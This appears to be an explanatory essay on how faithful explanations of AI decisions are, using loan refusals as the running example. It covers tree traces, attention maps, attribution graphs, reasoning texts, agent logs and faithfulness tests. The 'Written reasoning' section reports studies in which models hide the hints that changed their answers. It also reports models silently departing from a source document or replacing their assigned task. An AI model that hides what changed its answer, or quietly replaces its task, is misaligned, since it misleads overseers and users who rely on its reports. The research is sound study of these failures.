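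Lenders who want more accurate predictions often use boosted trees. The training procedure fits a small tree, fits a second to correct the first one's errors, and continues for hundreds of rounds. The score is the sum of all the trees' outputs. Suppose a model with 300 trees of four levels each puts an applicant's risk of default at 0.23. Her trace then consists of 300 paths and 1,200 tests. Many of these tests check the same input at slightly different cut-offs, such as an income below £31,200 in one tree and below £29,850 in another.

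Such models usually add up log-odds. If the starting value is −2.20 (a risk of about 10%), the 300 trees together add 0.99 to reach −1.21 (a risk of 23%), an average of about 0.003 per tree. The lender's threshold of 0.20 is −1.39 in log-odds, so the applicant is refused by a margin of 0.18, and many different groups of trees contribute that much. The trace is as exact as the two-level path, but it does not single out anything the officer could check. Tree SHAP condenses it into one bar per input, which brings back the problem of choosing a comparison case.

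A surrogate tree is easy to read but only approximates the model that made the decision. The lender runs the boosted model on, say, 10,000 past applications and trains one small tree to predict its decisions. The officer then reads the applicant's path through the small tree. The usual measure of the tree's quality is how often it agrees with the boosted model. At 94% agreement, the two reach different decisions on 600 of the 10,000 applications. Many of these are probably borderline, because a small error in the score is enough to flip them, and borderline refusals are the ones an officer is most likely to reconsider.

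A surrogate tree can agree with the model on every decision and still show a path that misrepresents how the model decides. In the earlier example of 100 past applicants, high debt and a credit card at its limit always occur together, so a tree with the single test "card at its limit" agrees with the loan formula on every decision, although the formula ignores the card. If an officer corrected an entry that wrongly showed an applicant's card at its limit, the tree would approve her, but the formula would still refuse her.

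Visual tools for tree models often show something other than trees. In *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 184 papers on visual tools for machine learning. They found tree-based models paired with tree-shaped drawings less often than they had expected.

### Attention maps

Neural networks have no branches to follow. Most language models are transformers, a kind of network that passes a text through many layers as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a lender uses one to read applicants' bank statements and letters and recommend a decision. In each layer, components known as attention heads move information between tokens. For token i, a head computes a weight a(i,j) for every token j up to that point. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is

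Σ a(i,j) × v(j)

where v(j) is the information it reads from token j. An attention map draws the weights as lines or shading over the text.

These weights are part of the computation, so the map is exact, but it shows only a small part of that computation and leaves out v, the information the head reads from each word. Suppose a head gives "overdraft" a weight of 0.7 and "salary" a weight of 0.2. At full weight, the information from "overdraft" would move the score by 0.1 and the information from "salary" would move it by 3. Their actual effects are then 0.07 and 0.6, so "salary" affects the score more than eight times as much as "overdraft", even though its line on the map is fainter.

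Lines in later layers are even harder to interpret. By then the position of "salary" also carries information that earlier heads brought from elsewhere in the text, so a strong line to it may have little to do with the applicant's pay. A large model has many heads in each layer, and the map shows none of the processing between them.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a more ambitious attempt to trace the steps inside a language model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. The method comes from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*. A graph of the network's own neurons would be of little use because single neurons tend to serve several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore build a substitute for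 the model and trace that:

1. Train new units, called features, to reproduce the output of the network's neuron layers. The training penalises both inaccuracy and the number of features active at once, so that only a few respond to any given text. The largest set for Haiku has 30 million features.
2. Put the features in place of the neuron layers.
3. For the text under study, add whatever correction each layer needs to match the original exactly, and fix the attention weights at the values they had in the original.
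4. Draw each active feature as a node. The edge from one feature to another is the activity of the first times the strength of the connection, and the edges that lead into a feature add up to its total input.
5. Delete nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.
6. Name the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group related ones by hand.

Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals, and when they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

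Such tests have to use the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies attribution graphs to an image generator, points out that an experiment on the substitute agrees with the graph by definition, because the graph was extracted from the substitute.

The substitute model only approximates the original. Without the corrections in step 3, the best version for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on a set of texts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. The corrections force the outputs to match, but the two models may still work differently inside. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were reasonably similar one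 layer later but diverged over further layers. The substitute may also reach in one step a result that the original reaches in two, because an early feature can feed all later layers directly.

The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. These feed into other nodes, but nothing leads into them and nobody can interpret them, so a decision can't be traced back past one. In one test, Haiku refused a request for malicious software that was written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal to its origin. They attributed this to the text being so unlike the usual material. A bank would probably have the same difficulty with unusual documents, for which it would most want a trace.

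The graphs also leave out steps that run through the attention weights, because those weights are held fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for its answer, B, showed that a feature for correct answers was active on that option, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that step ran through the attention weights. The researchers report that this makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

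Reading a pruned graph takes expert work. The standard pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%, but it often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. If a similar rate held for loan files, an officer who asked for a graph of one refusal would usually get nothing he could use.

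The method is more practical for a model validator, who can choose which cases to study and spend days on them. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since rebuilt it for small models that anyone can download, such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is the most accessible trace of a language model because an officer can read it without special training. It is a report on how the model reached its answer, but it can also influence that answer, because the model uses the text as input when it produces the answer. The text may omit other influences, and the answer may not depend on it at all.

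Researchers test for omissions with hints. In the lender's case, suppose the model recommends approving a file. Someone then adds a line to the same file saying that the branch manager expects this applicant to default, and the model recommends refusal. If the reasoning discusses only income and debts, it has left out what changed the result. The experiments usually follow the same pattern with multiple-choice questions:

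1. Put a question to the model and record its answer.
2. Repeat the question with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the reasoning texts in these cases acknowledge the hint.

Some switches happen by chance because a model can give different answers to the same question. But the design gives researchers a known cause to look for, which they rarely have.

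*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, published in January 2025, used seven kinds of hint. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, mentioned the hint in 59.4% of switched answers for one kind, in 6% to 34% for five others, and never for the seventh. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training, mentioned it in at most 6.7% of switched answers for any kind. A mention also did not prove that the hint had influenced the answer. Even for the hint that R1 acknowledged most often, more than a third of the answers that mentioned it were ones R1 had not switched.

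Rates for the same model also differ between experiments. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases, and cites a figure of 39% from a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues. The two experiments used different questions, hints and scoring methods, so the gap does not show an improvement, and no single percentage describes how complete a model's reasoning text is.

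*Lie to Me* also compared the reasoning with the final answer that follows it, by searching both for words that referred to the hint.

| Model | Reasoning text mentions the hint | Final answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

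A word search is a crude measure. For R1 it gives 95.5%, while the researchers got 74.8% by having another language model judge the texts. But its imprecision can't explain differences as large as those between the columns. With the first three models, an officer who saw only the final answer, as users of many products do, would almost never learn about the branch manager's remark, while a colleague who could also read the reasoning usually would.

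A hint experiment does not show whether the model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer. Other researchers test this by removing the information in one reasoning step from the model's parameters and checking whether the answer changes. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), which reviews this work, answers often do not depend on the written reasoning, even when it is long and plausible. The dependence is stronger for problems that take a lot of computation and for models trained to reason. A routine loan file may be an easy case in which a model could reach the same recommendation without writing out its reasoning.

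The newest results show that models also differ in how their reasoning leaves things out. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026) tested whether models stick to a source document they have to work from. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts on one group of documents, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source after reasoning about the document's structure without mentioning the change. DeepSeek-V3 kept to the source in 81.3% of cases.

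The paper treats Claude's pattern as more dangerous because the reasoning looks responsible, and a reader who has not seen the original instruction cannot tell that the model has replaced its task. For an officer, GPT-4o's pattern seems worse. Suppose the task was to summarise an applicant's letter about a disputed debt. If the model writes in its reasoning that the letter is probably untrue, an officer who knows the task can see what went wrong. If it describes the letter's layout and then leaves the dispute out of the summary, the officer has to read the letter himself.

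Reasoning text is informative, often more so than the answer beneath it. An officer can treat what it mentions as leads to check, but a factor it does not mention may still have influenced the answer.

### Logs of what an agent did

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as searches, databases and programs, to work through a task. Its log is an external trace that records steps such as fetching a credit bureau file, searching the web for the applicant's employer, running an affordability calculation and recommending refusal. The log is a reliable record of what happened if the surrounding software writes each entry as it carries out the action. The law requires some organisations to keep such records.

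The log does not show what caused the recommendation. The web search came before the refusal, but the agent might have refused without it. To find out, someone has to run the agent again without the search result, preferably several times, because an agent may act differently on each run. Logs often include the agent's own notes on why it did something, but these may be incomplete in the same ways as other written reasoning.

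Decisions are also hard to trace when an agent runs for a long time. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers whose agents work unattended, in some cases for more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble working out what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an experiment had used a sample of 20 instead of 2,000. Another found that a single wrong condition in the code had invalidated an entire experiment, and noticed only because the result looked suspicious to an expert. A third confirmed that the agent had followed its plan but later found an error in how it had carried the plan out.

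### What visual tools have achieved

Atlas, the tool that Suh and colleagues built in response, draws an agent's run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each node is one turn by the agent. Opening a node shows what the agent did, why, and which papers, experiments or findings resulted. Side branches show options that the agent postponed or ruled out, with the reasons. Users can also start from a finding and follow links back to the decision that led to it.

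Fourteen researchers each reviewed two completed runs on topics from their own work, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer. They had about 20 minutes for each run, and the runs contained 170 items on average. Participants rated how well they could see what the agent had decided and why, giving Atlas a median of 6.0 out of 7 and the ordinary workspace 3.8. They also reported less mental effort with Atlas. The ordinary workspace contained the same account of postponed and rejected options, but it was hard to find in a long chat transcript, so the improvement came from the layout.

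The study did not measure whether people found more errors, and Suh and colleagues state that their ratings do not establish better verification. One case was encouraging, though. During a week in which six participants used Atlas freely, one of them believed from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, then learned from the tree that the agent had failed to obtain the intended dataset.

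The side branches also call for caution, because the agent writes them. When it has to choose a direction, its instructions require it to list two or three postponed options unless only one path is plausible. Some of these options may exist only because the instructions require a list, though a reader may assume that the agent weighed them before choosing. Two participants in the free trial looked for the reasoning behind such choices and could not find it.

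*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for written reasoning, which can run to thousands of words. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divided reasoning texts from DeepSeek R1 into four phases and wrote a short summary of each part. The phases are defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it, and settling on an answer. One display shows them as blocks that open when clicked, and the other shows them as a timeline. In both, the user can click through to the original text. Gemini's summaries can add errors, and Felder and colleagues do not claim that the written reasoning matches what happened inside R1.

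They tested the displays on 18 people, who each worked through three problems, one with plain text and one with each display.

| Measure | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median quality of participants' summaries of the model's strategy (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Median error in estimating the share of reasoning spent on checking (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Median workload (0 to 100) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
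| Participants who judged the model's answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The result in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because the displays showed the share directly. The displays brought no gain in the last row, which matters most to someone deciding whether to overrule a model. A gain was unlikely, because anyone can check the answers to such easy problems without reading the reasoning. One problem was how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. With harder problems, the displays might help people find mistakes, or the neat summaries might make a wrong answer more convincing. This experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

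Tools also differ in how much opportunity they give users to act. Xing and colleagues recorded what users did with the tools in the 184 papers they studied, all from the main visualisation conference between 2016 and 2025. In 60.3% of the papers, users took concrete actions inside the tool. In 12.5%, they acted outside it, for example by changing code. Another 12.0% described only envisioned actions, and 15.2% reported none. Many papers in the last group aim to explain models, and Xing and colleagues wonder how the resulting understanding leads to any improvement.

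The 60.3% does not measure overrides. Most of the tools serve people developing a model, and the most common actions there were adjusting the model's settings, changing its inputs and selecting training examples. A validator or developer might do these things, but a loan officer reviewing one refusal would not. The survey also counted what papers reported and did not test whether the changes improved the models.

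### What a trace of one run leaves out

Even an exact trace of one run covers only that run. An officer who wants to know whether the stranger's missed payment changed the decision needs a second run without it. With a complete drawing of a small decision tree, he doesn't need a second run, because the drawing also shows the leaves that the first one did not reach. Atlas shows why the agent ruled out certain branches but not where they would have led, because the agent never followed them. Attribution graphs normally show only active features, although an answer may depend on a feature that stayed inactive. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when it recognises a name. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about known people with prompts about invented ones.

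A trace, like an attribution chart, does not show whether the result was right, although its shape may contain clues. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), on language models that answer questions from retrieved documents, found that correct answers tended to have deeper and better connected attribution graphs, while the graphs of unfaithful answers were more fragmented. The researchers trained a classifier to estimate from a graph how likely its answer is to be faithful. The classifier has to learn from many answers that someone has already checked, and it gives only a probability for a new one. A lender could use these probabilities to decide which files an officer should open first, but the officer would still have to compare each file with the bureau's record.

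## How to test whether an explanation is faithful

We cannot test an explanation of a refusal by comparing it with the model's real reasons, because nobody has a list of them. A boosted model stores thousands of cut-offs and a neural network stores millions of weights, but neither contains a statement such as "refused because of missed payments". Even the small loan formula s = 2d + m + 2dm, which anyone can read in full, does not determine how many of an applicant's five points are due to her debt. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that if we knew what mattered to a model, we would not need to estimate it.

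Researchers test an explanation by changing the input, the training data or the model itself, and checking whether the result is what they would expect if the explanation were true. Each test checks one aspect of the model's observable behaviour, not whether the explanation gives the actual reasons for its output, so an explanation can pass one test and fail another.

### Three measures of faithfulness

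Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) begin *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* with three existing measures. In the formulas below, x is the applicant's file, s(x) is her score, and R is the set of inputs the explanation names. Higher scores count towards refusal.

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the tester removes the named inputs:

s(x) − s(x without R)

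A large fall is a good result, because it means that the score depended on those inputs.

Sufficiency is the fall in the score when the tester removes everything except the named inputs:

s(x) − s(x with only R)

Here a small fall is good. Confusingly, a low sufficiency score means that the named inputs are sufficient.

Infidelity is for explanations that give every input a number:

E[ (φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))² ]

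I is a change that the tester subtracts from the file, φ is the list of attributions, and φ·I is the fall in the score that the attributions predict for that change. The formula squares the gap between the predicted and actual falls, and E averages the squares over all the changes tested, so a result of zero means that every prediction was exact.

In the loan formula, the applicant with both high debt and missed payments scores 5. If removing an input means setting it to 0, an explanation that names her debt has a comprehensiveness of 4 and a sufficiency of 3, while one that names her missed payments has a comprehensiveness of 3 and a sufficiency of 4. The debt explanation is better on both measures, because higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

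Infidelity is less clear-cut because the tester's choice of changes can determine which chart scores better. The Shapley values for this applicant are 3 and 2, and the slopes in a gradient chart are 4 and 3. If the tester removes one problem at a time, the score falls by 4 or by 3, so the gradient chart has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley chart has an infidelity of 1. If the tester always removes both, the score falls by 5. The Shapley chart then has an infidelity of 0, and the gradient chart, which predicts a fall of 7, has an infidelity of 4.

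### A case in which two measures conflict

Suppose a lender buys data from two credit bureaus, and its model has a field from each, a and b, that records whether the applicant has a delinquency (a seriously overdue debt). The score is

s = 5 × max(a, b)

so one recorded delinquency is as bad as two. Both bureaus report the same overdue debt for our applicant, so a and b are both 1 and she scores 5.

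| Fields the explanation names | Score with only those fields | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score without those fields | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| a | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| a and b | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

An explanation that names only a scores as well on sufficiency as one that names both fields, but as badly on comprehensiveness as one that names nothing. Both results are correct, because a is enough to produce the score, but removing a doesn't change the score while b is still there.

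The result that matters depends on what the officer is doing. If the overdue debt belongs to a stranger and he corrects only entry a, the score stays at 5 and the refusal stands, so he needs an explanation with high comprehensiveness. If he has already confirmed with one bureau that the debt is hers, he may only want to know whether that entry is enough for a refusal or whether he has to check the rest of the file, and he can use sufficiency to find out.

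Tests that remove inputs one after another also have trouble with such either-or rules. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) note in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that the input removed first will look useless, because removing it changes nothing. If the tester removes a first, b gets all the credit, and vice versa.

The conflict can be worse. Shanklin and colleagues built a four-input model that scores one case at 20, and three attribution charts for that case. They tested each chart's sufficiency and comprehensiveness using the two inputs with the highest attributions.

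| Attributions for inputs 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each chart wins on one measure. The model is not perverse, either: adding an input never lowers its score.

Such disagreements also occur with real models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, cites experiments in which several popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly, and the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another. The review recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. That is sensible, but it gives a bank no way to decide between conflicting scores.

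### Choosing a test by the explanation's use

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to decide. They split a faithfulness test into three parts:

1. The comparisons: which altered files x′ the tester runs through the model.
2. The assessment: what counts as a good response by the model to each of them.
3. The aggregation: how the tester combines the assessments into one number.

The faithfulness of an explanation is A[ℓ(s(x), s(x′))], where the comparison files x′ are drawn from a chosen distribution, ℓ is the assessment and A is the aggregation. The explanation has to affect the comparison files or the assessment, because otherwise every explanation would get the same score. The paper rewrites eight existing measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

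| Measure | What the tester changes | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Any inputs, drawn from a chosen distribution of changes | Attributions predict each change in the score |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of inputs, all of the same size | Attributions rise and fall with the changes in the score |
| Comprehensiveness | Removes the named inputs | Score falls |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Scrambles the top-ranked inputs, a few more at each step | Score falls quickly |
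| Prediction gap on important features | Adds noise to the top-ranked inputs | Score moves a lot in either direction |
| Sufficiency | Removes everything except the named inputs | Score stays high |
| Insertion curve | Starts from a blurred image and restores the top-ranked pixels | Score recovers quickly |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Adds noise to all but the top-ranked inputs | Score hardly moves |

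Faithfulness correlation aggregates by computing a correlation. The other seven take an average.

Shanklin and colleagues then attribute the disagreement between the measures to ambiguity in the explanations. They take faithfulness to mean that an explanation's claim about the model is accurate, but an attribution chart or a list of inputs doesn't specify what that claim is, so there is nothing definite to test until someone settles it. For example, "Refused because of field a" can mean that the score depends on a, or that a is enough to produce it. In the duplicate-field case, the first claim is false and the second is true. Shanklin and colleagues reject the view that the measures disagree because people have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as they do about fairness. They also reject the view that the measures capture the same quantity with different accuracy, as two thermometers might.

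On this view, only the explanation's use can settle the choice. The paper lists three kinds of consideration: the form of the explanation and what it should explain, any rules on what it must disclose, and the purposes of the disclosure. For an officer looking for wrong entries, these favour comparisons in which he corrects entries that might really be wrong, and an assessment based on how far the score then falls. They give less guidance on aggregation. An average over many changes can hide one large error. A validator might tolerate such an error across a million files, but it could ruin the explanation for one applicant.

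I think this diagnosis of the duplicate-field case is right, but the framework admits only tests that judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original and altered files. None of the eight measures checks whether an explanation matches the model's internal computation, which someone might consider necessary for faithfulness. The agreement about what faithfulness means is therefore partly a result of which tests the paper included. Shanklin and colleagues restrict their conclusion to tests of this kind. A stated use also does not always leave a single candidate, and a vendor could describe the use in whatever way suits its tool. Still, a report of "92% faithful" tells the bank very little unless the vendor also describes the comparisons, the assessment and the aggregation.

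### Test inputs unlike any real case

All eight measures run the model on altered files, many of which could not belong to anyone. In the example with duplicate fields, if both bureaus always report the same debts, every real applicant has either a = b = 0 or a = b = 1. The formula s = 2.5a + 2.5b then gives every real applicant the same score as 5 × max(a, b). But an explanation that names only a has a sufficiency and a comprehensiveness of 2.5 under the first formula, and 0 under the second. The results differ only because the tests use files in which the bureaus disagree. The lender's data contain no such files, so the training data did not determine how the model treats them.

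A test result can still matter when the change makes the file unusual. An officer who corrects one bureau's entry creates such a file, and the model's output for it will decide the case, however arbitrary that output is. The problem is more serious when the tester removes inputs only to see whether they mattered, since the score may change because the file has become unusual.

Hooker and colleagues measured the size of this effect with a network that recognises objects in photographs. Its accuracy was 76.68% on intact pictures, but fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged pictures therefore still contained most of the information, and the original network had failed largely because it had not been trained on such pictures.

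Their remedy is remove and retrain, or ROAR. The tester computes a heatmap for every picture, deletes the pixels the heatmap ranks highest, trains a new network on the altered pictures and measures its accuracy. The better the heatmaps, the further accuracy should fall. On a small artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only 4 of them informative, a ranking that put the uninformative inputs first still appeared to work when the researchers did not retrain. When they did retrain, accuracy held until they began to remove the informative inputs.

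Hooker and colleagues applied the test to 18 ways of computing heatmaps on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each variant. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals passing back through the network) did no better than deleting pixels at random, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. The first averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the picture, and the second takes the variance of the gradients across those copies.

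After retraining, the tester is no longer examining the model that made the decision. Suppose a and b carry the same information, and a lender's model uses only a. If the tester deletes a and retrains, the new model will use b and do just as well, so the test will wrongly reject the explanation that the original model relied on a. Zhou and colleagues make this objection in general form. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone, and they suggest deleting more and more inputs and looking for a sudden drop.

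A heatmap's shape also affects its ROAR result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heatmaps without using the network or the pictures. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet a standard blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing filter did so in 74. This is probably because deleting a solid patch hides more of a picture's content than deleting the same number of scattered pixels. When they deleted half of each bird photograph at random, a retrained network was right 71% of the time if the deleted pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed one rectangle. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best-performing methods tended to remove whole objects, so the shape of the heatmaps may partly explain those methods' results. Blurring is not a concern for a bank's loan files, which have no neighbouring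 pixels, but loan files do have many redundant inputs.

### Randomising the model

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot be showing what the network learned.

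Plain gradients changed, as did GradCAM, a method that works from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation and a combination of it with GradCAM hardly changed. Their heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a trained model. With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, so somebody judging by eye might not have noticed the change.

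Another test is to shuffle the labels of the training pictures and train networks until they have memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. When this was done, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing sensible about digits.

These results made many people wary of attractive heatmaps, but later work cast doubt on the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of the failures came from the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a heatmap for a random network may reasonably highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld built images with two objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network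 and both objects for the random one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that pure noise scores very well on these checks, because two noisy heatmaps have nothing in common. They also show that a faithful heatmap should partly survive randomisation of the upper layers. If a network's lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, replacing the upper layers cannot make the output depend on it, so the lake should stay blank in the heatmap. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did badly under randomisation but clearly beat plain and integrated gradients in a test that covered up parts of the picture.

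*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, still lists weight randomisation as a test of fidelity. The test is an easy way to catch some unfaithful explanations. If a lender randomises its model's weights and the bars in the chart explaining an applicant's refusal stay the same, the chart reflects the applicant's file rather than the model, and someone should find out why. A chart that does change may still be wrong, so the test is a poor way to rank explanation tools.

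### Planting a known reason

Nobody knows the real reasons for a trained model's decisions, so some researchers give the model a reason they chose, but it is hard to make sure the model uses it. In one earlier attempt, the backgrounds in pictures of dogs and birds matched the labels perfectly, and a good explanation was supposed to point to the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on these pictures could also recognise the animals alone, so an explanation that pointed to the animal was not necessarily wrong.

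Their own method closes this gap. A loan version would go as follows:

1. Take past loan files and replace "repaid" or "defaulted" with the result of a coin toss. Nothing in the file now predicts the label.
2. Add a mark, such as branch code 17, to every file with the label "defaulted".
3. Train a model, and keep it only if it is highly accurate on new files. It must be using the branch code, because everything else gives it a 50% chance of being right.
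4. Run the explanation tool and measure what share of the total attribution goes to the branch code. It should be close to 100%.

Zhou and colleagues did this with photographs of similar bird species, adding a watermark, a blur, a colour shift or another visible change. They trained 100 networks and tested five heatmap methods on the 70 that were more than 95% accurate. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside the altered area. That area covered 40% of the picture, so a random heatmap would have scored 40%, and SHAP's score was about halfway between random and perfect. No method was consistently close to 100%.

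When scoring explanations, Zhou and colleagues count attribution to any place where a mark might have appeared, because a model can use the absence of a mark as evidence. In the loan version, attribution to the branch field should count even for an applicant without code 17.

Tests on tabular data must measure separately whether an explanation finds the inputs that matter in the data and whether it finds those that matter to the model. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) uses a dataset with three informative inputs and seven redundant ones, and scores LIME separately on each measure. A model may well rely on a redundant input, in which case a faithful explanation has to name that input. LIME became unfaithful when it sampled too wide a neighbourhood, probably because the model was too nonlinear there for a linear fit.

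*XAI-Units* (2025) tests explanations on models that the researchers wrote by hand, so they know what the models compute, and runs the same tests on trained models for comparison. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) plants rules for six decision models and counts only the cases where the model followed the rule.

Planted reasons come closest to giving the tester a right answer, but they are usually simple and strong, while the reasons in a real loan model are often weak, numerous and entangled. There is reason to distrust a tool that misses a planted branch code, but even a tool that finds it may miss a combination of seasonal pay and a recent move. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which also tests explanations on artificial data, warns that results on real data may differ. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that tests with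 known locations and tests that remove inputs can disagree about the same explanation, and that neither measures faithfulness directly.

### An impossibility theorem

The tests so far check particular tools for faults. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a whole class of tools, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than guessing on some questions.

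The questions are about small changes to the applicant's details, such as whether her score would fall if she repaid a little of her debt. For example, two models might use only the amount of debt to score an applicant who owes £30,000, with a debt-free profile as the reference.

| Debt | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0 | 0 |
| £20,000 | 1.33 | 3 |
| £25,000 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
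| £30,000 (the applicant) | 2 | 2 |

The attributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score, so debt gets a bar of 2 in both models. If she repays £5,000, her score falls to 1.67 in model A but rises to 2.5 in model B, and nobody can tell from the bar which will happen. Model B might have learned its odd shape from records in which only wealthy people could borrow large sums.

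The theorem makes this general. It has three assumptions:

- The tool is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output for the reference cases. Linear means that if the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the number it would get if its own function were the whole model.
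- The input can vary over some range around the applicant's value, and at least some of the reference cases lie outside the part of that range that the question is about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple bent straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the applicant and any number on the bar, there is a model that has both. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the applicant and produce the same bar. Completeness lets a model's behaviour near the reference cases set the number, as in the debt example, and linearity prevents the other inputs from revealing the difference between the models.

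Suppose an officer adopts some rule for reading the bars, such as "a positive bar means that repaying will help". Its sensitivity is how often the rule detects one of the two behaviours, in the worst case over all such models, and its specificity is how often it recognises the other. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 for each behaviour. Always answering "it will help" scores 1 for one behaviour and 0 for the other. Both strategies total 1, and no rule for reading the bars is guaranteed to score higher.

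This result may be a worst case, since lenders do not pick models at random from everything a neural network could represent, and a model as odd as B may be rare. The theorem also does not apply to linear models, for which the bars are right. In the first of two responses to this concern, Bilodeau and colleagues take a very simple family of models, a·xⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, which does not meet the theorem's flexibility assumption. Under mild conditions on the reference cases, the sign of the attribution still disagrees with the actual slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

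They also ran experiments on five tables of data, one on credit approval, and three collections of images, training ten networks on each. For 20 cases at a time, they moved one input up and down by as much as a tenth of its range, recorded what the network did, and checked whether the attribution would have predicted it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on the tables, probably because they describe the model's behaviour near the case, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

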